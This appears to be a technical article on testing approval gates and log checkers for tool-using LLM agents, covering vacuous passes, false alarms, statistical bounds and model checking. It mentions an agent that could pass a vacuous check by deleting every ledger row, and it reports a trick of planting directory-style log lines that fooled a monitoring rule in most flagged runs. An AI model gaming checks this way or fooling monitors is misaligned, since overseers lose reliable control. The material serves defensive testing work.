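These percentages measure different things, so a higher one doesn't mean a better checker or a safer agent. The faulty twin, which involves no attacker, illustrates the differences. The table assumes that each study had a log recording the approval and the start of the deletion.

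| Study | What it measures | Result for the faulty twin |
|---|---|---|
| *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* | how many attacks and how many benign runs a rule flags | a benign alarm, which counts against the rule |
| Elkoussy and Perez | how much of a procedure the agent followed | a partial score, such as 0.68 |
| *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* | whether the run obeyed every policy rule | a violation, or a blocked call if Agent-C is on |
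| Fu and colleagues | whether the task was finished and an attack succeeded | a finished task with no attack |

Only the third treats the early deletion as a plain failure, as an approval test should. Its figure for ordinary tasks, about 14% of runs with a violation, is the closest of these results to a rate of broken ordering rules. But that figure covers all of τ-bench's policy rules, and it measures what two models tried to do with no gate to block them. A developer who wants to know how often a harness starts a deletion too early still has to run the checker on that harness's own logs.

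## What a pass and a failure establish

Suppose the checker reports that c2 started at event 7 without a live approval. If the report is right, the claim "this harness never starts a destructive call before approval" is false, no matter how many other logs pass. But the developer can attribute the failure to the harness only after confirming that the log is accurate and that the translation and labels are right.

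If the approval is logged late, a correct run can look like one in which the harness didn't wait for approval. The developer then needs other evidence to distinguish them, such as the harness's code or the backup service's own record. If the service deleted backup 17 well before the person clicked to approve, the harness didn't wait.

Wrong labels can cause false alarms and hide violations at the same time. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, correcting two keyword errors raised the share of successful attacks flagged from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of benign runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. Someone has to look at what the call did to find a wrong label, because rerunning the test just repeats the same false alarm.

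Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies how strongly a failure indicates a real fault. If a finding would turn up with probability ε even when nothing is wrong, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds of a real fault by 1/ε. For example, if late entries and wrong labels would cause a report in 5% of tests of a sound harness, a report multiplies the odds by 20. Reading the log by hand can bring ε close to zero, so it is worth doing before anyone rewrites the gate.

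Even a confirmed failure doesn't show how often the fault occurs.

A pass supports only the conclusion that every call labelled destructive in this run had a live approval when it started. Even this depends on the log, and a false pass is harder to notice than a false alarm because nobody investigates it. The researchers who tested the rule about known payees also tried to fool it by adding to each flagged run one line that named the attacker's account in the format of a directory entry. The account then counted as known in 94.0% of the 403 flagged banking runs. The same trick worked on 99.0% of the 203 runs flagged for an email to an unknown recipient.

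They then changed the rule to trust a name only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted lines stopped working, and the new rule flagged the same number of runs in the original logs as the old one. More tests on ordinary logs would therefore not have revealed the weakness.

### Passes on logs without a deletion

In this run, the model looks at the backups and decides to keep them all:

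1. user message: "clear out old backups"
2. c1 `list_backups` requested
3. c1 started
4. c1 finished
5. model's reply: "All the backups are recent, so I kept them."
6. run ended

The checker passes this log, but a harness with no approval gate would have produced the same log. This is a *vacuous pass*, because the events the rule is about never happened.

The problem is well known in *model checking*, in which a program explores every state that a model of a system can reach and tests whether a formula always holds. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the example of a rule that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement. A system that never sends a request satisfies this rule. Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that model checkers give a counterexample when a formula fails, but most give no supporting evidence when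 it holds.

Beer and colleagues, who raised the issue in 1997, proposed a definition that also works for logs. A formula passes vacuously if some part of it can be replaced with any other formula without changing the result. In "always (d → once a)", the part to replace is "once a". Replacing it with "false", the hardest option to satisfy, gives "always (d → false)", which means that no deletion ever starts. If the log passes that formula, it would pass with any replacement, so the approvals made no difference.

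A developer can run this test with the existing Python code by emptying the list of approvers and calling `check` again. The correct run now fails at event 8, so its original pass depended on the approval. The log above still passes, so its pass was vacuous.

Vacuous checks are easy to write and hard to spot in review. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined a catalogue of their own checks that decide whether an agent has finished its work. They found 47 vacuous ones, all in code that had shipped and passed review. One check on a ledger required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both requirements, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. The prompt prohibited deleting rows, but no code enforced that.

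The same search of their test suite found 14 vacuous tests. Three were security tests that still passed after the function that registers tools was replaced with one that did nothing. These counts come from one team's code and can't be used as a rate for others. But `check` has the same weakness, because it returns `None` whenever it finds no violations, even if the log is empty.

To fix this, the test should also check that the situation came up, by requiring the log to contain a deletion request followed by an approval request for the same call. The translator has to keep both entries for this check, although the approval rule doesn't need them.

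Beer's definition is too strict to use alone here. When a person refuses c2 and the harness correctly doesn't delete the backup, no deletion starts, so the log still passes with "false" in place of "once a". Yet the run is good evidence about the gate, because the model issued a deletion request and the harness didn't carry it out.

One kind of run isn't enough, though. The table shows how four harnesses would do in three tests. The test with a delayed "yes" also requires the deletion to start after the approval.

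| Harness | No deletion requested | Person says yes after a delay | Person says no after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| works correctly | pass | pass | pass |
| doesn't wait for the answer | pass | **fail** | **fail** |
| treats any answer as "yes" | pass | pass | **fail** |
| never runs a deletion | pass | **fail** | pass |

The test without a deletion doesn't distinguish between these harnesses. The refusal test exposes both dangerous faults, and the delayed "yes" test exposes the harness that is safe only because it never does the job.

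### Does the gate hold, or does the model ask?

The correct run is consistent with the claim that the harness blocks unapproved calls whatever the model requests. People often confuse this with the claim that a particular model asks before it deletes anything. The run counts against that claim. The model requested `delete_backup(17)` without asking anyone, and the person saw a question only because the harness showed one.

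| | The harness blocks unapproved calls | This model asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Event to check | the start of the deletion | the request for the deletion |
| What must come before it | an approval event | the person's "yes" to the model's question |
| Model used in the test | scripted, and misbehaves on purpose | the real model |
| What extra runs add | little, unless they take a new path through the code | a tighter limit on how often the model fails to ask |
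| Effect of one violation | refutes the claim | changes the estimated rate |

A test can pass even when the gate is broken if the model always requests approval before acting and stops when denied, because the gate never has to block anything. The test therefore needs a scripted model that acts without approval or after a denial.

Such tests also give more evidence per run. Kaur compares procedures by how much their results differ between faulty and sound systems. If a test finds a problem with probability 0.9 in a faulty system and 0.1 in a sound one, it is nine times as likely to find nothing when the system is sound. A tester who instead used sampling to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 samples to get the same evidence. Kaur chose these rates as an illustration, but a gate fault that appears only when the model reuses a call id is likely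 to be rare in live runs.

Repeating the same script 300 times adds little because the harness usually takes the same path each time, though repetition can expose a fault that depends on timing. It is better to count the paths through the approval code and write a script for each one, since general scenarios can miss most of them, as Joshi's did.

The stand-ins used in the scripts should refuse whatever the real services refuse, because otherwise a test can pass despite a fault. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a program launcher that tried to install a package in a way that many systems refuse. Its test passed because it used a fake Python interpreter that accepted every installation. Similarly, a fake approval service that accepts every token would let a harness pass even if it sent the wrong token.

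A few example runs with a real model are weak evidence about how that model behaves. Ferrando connects a language model to an agent that handles security incidents, with a monitor that guards six operations, including approval and destructive repairs. The article shows four runs, and in one the monitor blocks a report that contains a secret. Ferrando notes that four runs are not a statistical study of the model. The workflow also rules out steps that make no sense in the current state, so the model had fewer chances to get the order wrong.

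### How much clean runs show about a model

Let p be the probability that the model requests a deletion without asking first, in a run where a deletion comes up. If the runs are independent, the probability that n of them are all clean is:

`(1 − p)^n`

When p is 10%, 50 clean runs in a row have a probability of only 0.5%, so a tester who sees them can reasonably rule out 10%. When p is 2%, the probability is 36%, so 2% remains quite plausible. The usual convention is to rule out every p for which the clean result has a probability below 5%. The boundary is where `(1 − p)^n = 0.05`, which gives the upper limit:

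`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on p | Violations in 10,000 runs at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | about 2,600 |
| 50 | 5.8% | about 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. Kaur calculates that a limit of 1% requires 299 runs, and credits the underlying result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

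The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a result this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this model's rate is below the limit, because that chance would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

Some software gives a higher figure for the same data. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which divides the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. For 50 clean runs, its upper limit is 7.1% instead of 5.8%. Its lower limit is zero, since clean runs cannot rule out a model that always asks.

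The number n must exclude vacuous runs. If a tester does 300 runs and a deletion occurs in only 50 of them, the limit for runs with a deletion is 5.8%.

A team should decide what violation rate it can accept before it starts. If it can accept 1%, 50 clean runs aren't enough for a pass, but they aren't a failure either. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for this situation. A total of 300 runs would cost about $9 at the three cents a run that Bhardwaj paid in his experiments, or $1,500 to $4,500 at his estimate for complex tasks on a leading model.

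One violation would refute the harness claim, but it doesn't refute a claim about a rate. In 300 runs, it would raise the upper limit on the rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. It can even be evidence in the model's favour. By Kaur's formula, one violation in 520 runs supports a rate of 0.5% about seven times as strongly as a rate of 1%, because the tester would expect about five violations at 1%.

All this assumes that the runs are independent, and in practice several things can break that assumption:

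- The tester repeats a few tasks many times. Suppose 300 runs consist of 30 runs on each of ten tasks. If the task alone decides whether the model asks, there are really only ten observations, and the limit is 25.9%.
- The runs share something, such as cached replies or a memory file in which the agent noted that it should ask.
- The model recognises that it is in a test. Kaur notes that a model which then follows a single strategy makes all the results depend on that one decision, so extra runs add much less information.

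A provider may also change the model partway through the test. The runs could still be independent, but they would no longer measure a single rate, and the limit might not apply to the model people use afterwards.

Even independent runs are useful only if they resemble real use. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, the checks wrongly accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results, which gave an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of wrong acceptance. They then froze the checks and damaged the results in new ways, and the checks wrongly accepted 23.3%. The first set had guided the repairs, so the low rate showed mainly that the team had fixed the problems it already knew about. A team that adjusts its prompt until 300 test runs are clean will have the same problem, and needs new tasks for the final measurement.

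### What the approval rule doesn't cover

An approval event shows that an authorised person's "yes" reached the harness, but not that the person understood the question. If the dialog contained only `delete_backup(17)`, Dana may have approved the deletion without knowing which backup that was. A log could record how long the dialog was open, and an answer after 200 milliseconds would be suspicious, but Dana could also leave the dialog open for ten minutes without reading it.

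The test also doesn't show that the deletion was a good idea. Backup 17 may have been the last good copy, and even a fully informed person can mistakenly choose to delete it.

The test provides no evidence about damage from calls that the labels miss. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, this gap accounts for all 136 STAC attacks that the rules missed.

An agent that does nothing passes every approval test, so a second test has to check that the agent makes progress. In the backup example, the tester could give the agent a folder in which backup 17 is clearly out of date, approve the deletion, and check that backup 17 is gone and the others remain. A change that makes the gate stricter can easily improve results on the approval test and worsen them on the progress test.

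The progress test also needs evidence that the agent ran. Bhardwaj and colleagues had an agent whose program exited in every run without doing anything, because a missing environment variable stopped it from loading its settings. The agent appeared to have used up all its attempts and failed each time, and their log didn't show whether it had made four failed attempts or none.

### Is testing redundant if the harness blocks calls?

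In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) argue that recording a tool call is no substitute for controlling it, since the record comes after the attempt. Their system intercepts each call before it runs and can hold risky ones until a reviewer allows or blocks them. In their tests, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces rules much like the approval rule, which allow an action only after a specific guard. If a harness has a gate like these, an unapproved deletion should never reach the log, so checking the log could seem pointless.

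The argument is right about prevention. A checker can't restore a backup, so a team that can build only one should choose the gate over the checker. But the argument depends on the gate working, and the gate is code that can regress, as Cursor's "ask" setting did.

Yuan and colleagues' results also have limits that apply to most gates. They chose the 48 attacks themselves, so the formula for clean runs doesn't apply, and they acknowledge that new variants may get through. Their system doesn't protect against calls made outside the client software it monitors, and the harness's event log probably wouldn't record those calls either. Their gate waits up to five minutes for a reviewer, and a team should use the script in which nobody answers to check what happens when that time runs out.

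A checker that shares the gate's code or labels also shares its mistakes, such as treating `drop_table` as a read. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar fault in a check for invented legal citations. The check used one list of known court reporters (the published series of court decisions) both to find citations and to validate them. It never found a made-up citation to a series that wasn't on the list, so the document passed.

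Separate code is better, but it can still contain the same mistake. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish separation in structure from independence of errors. If one language model wrote both the gate and the checker, both may implement the same wrong version of the rule. It is safer for someone who hasn't read the gate's code to write the checker from the rule.

### Model checking the gate's design

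A model checker can try every order of events, while tests try only some. Exhaustive checking isn't feasible for the language model because, as Bhardwaj notes, natural language makes its set of states effectively infinite. But the gate's design can be small enough to check exhaustively, and the model of the gate doesn't need to predict the language model's behaviour, because it can let any request arrive at any time.

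For one call, suppose the approval can be absent, live or withdrawn, and the gate can be waiting, have checked the approval, or have started the tool. That gives at most nine states. If the design checks the approval in one step and starts the tool in the next, a model checker will find this path:

1. The person approves c2.
2. The gate checks and finds a live approval.
3. The person presses Stop.
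4. The gate starts c2.

This breaks the refined rule, because a withdrawal came between the approval and the start. A scripted test could easily miss it, since the Stop has to arrive in the instant between steps 2 and 4. One way to fix the design is to make the check and the start a single step that a Stop can't interrupt.

The number of states grows quickly with the number of parallel calls. Ten calls can produce up to 9^10 combinations, or about 3.5 billion, not counting helpers or restarts. Developers therefore usually check small cases with two or three calls, which often reveal the mistakes in a design but don't prove that larger cases are correct.

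A proof about the design also doesn't cover the code. If a developer drops the "wait" from the harness, the model of the gate doesn't change and still passes the model checker. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that their system always stops within a budget, but they found six cases where they had declared a limit and no code enforced it. One of those limits was an assumption in one of their proofs. The model also leaves out wrong labels and misleading log entries unless someone adds them.

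For a harness that handles one call at a time, scripted tests probably catch most of what a model checker would, with less work. Model checking becomes worthwhile when approvals, stops and restarts can overlap across several calls, because a person is unlikely to think of every possible order. The team can turn each bad path the checker finds into a scripted test and run it on every new version of the code.
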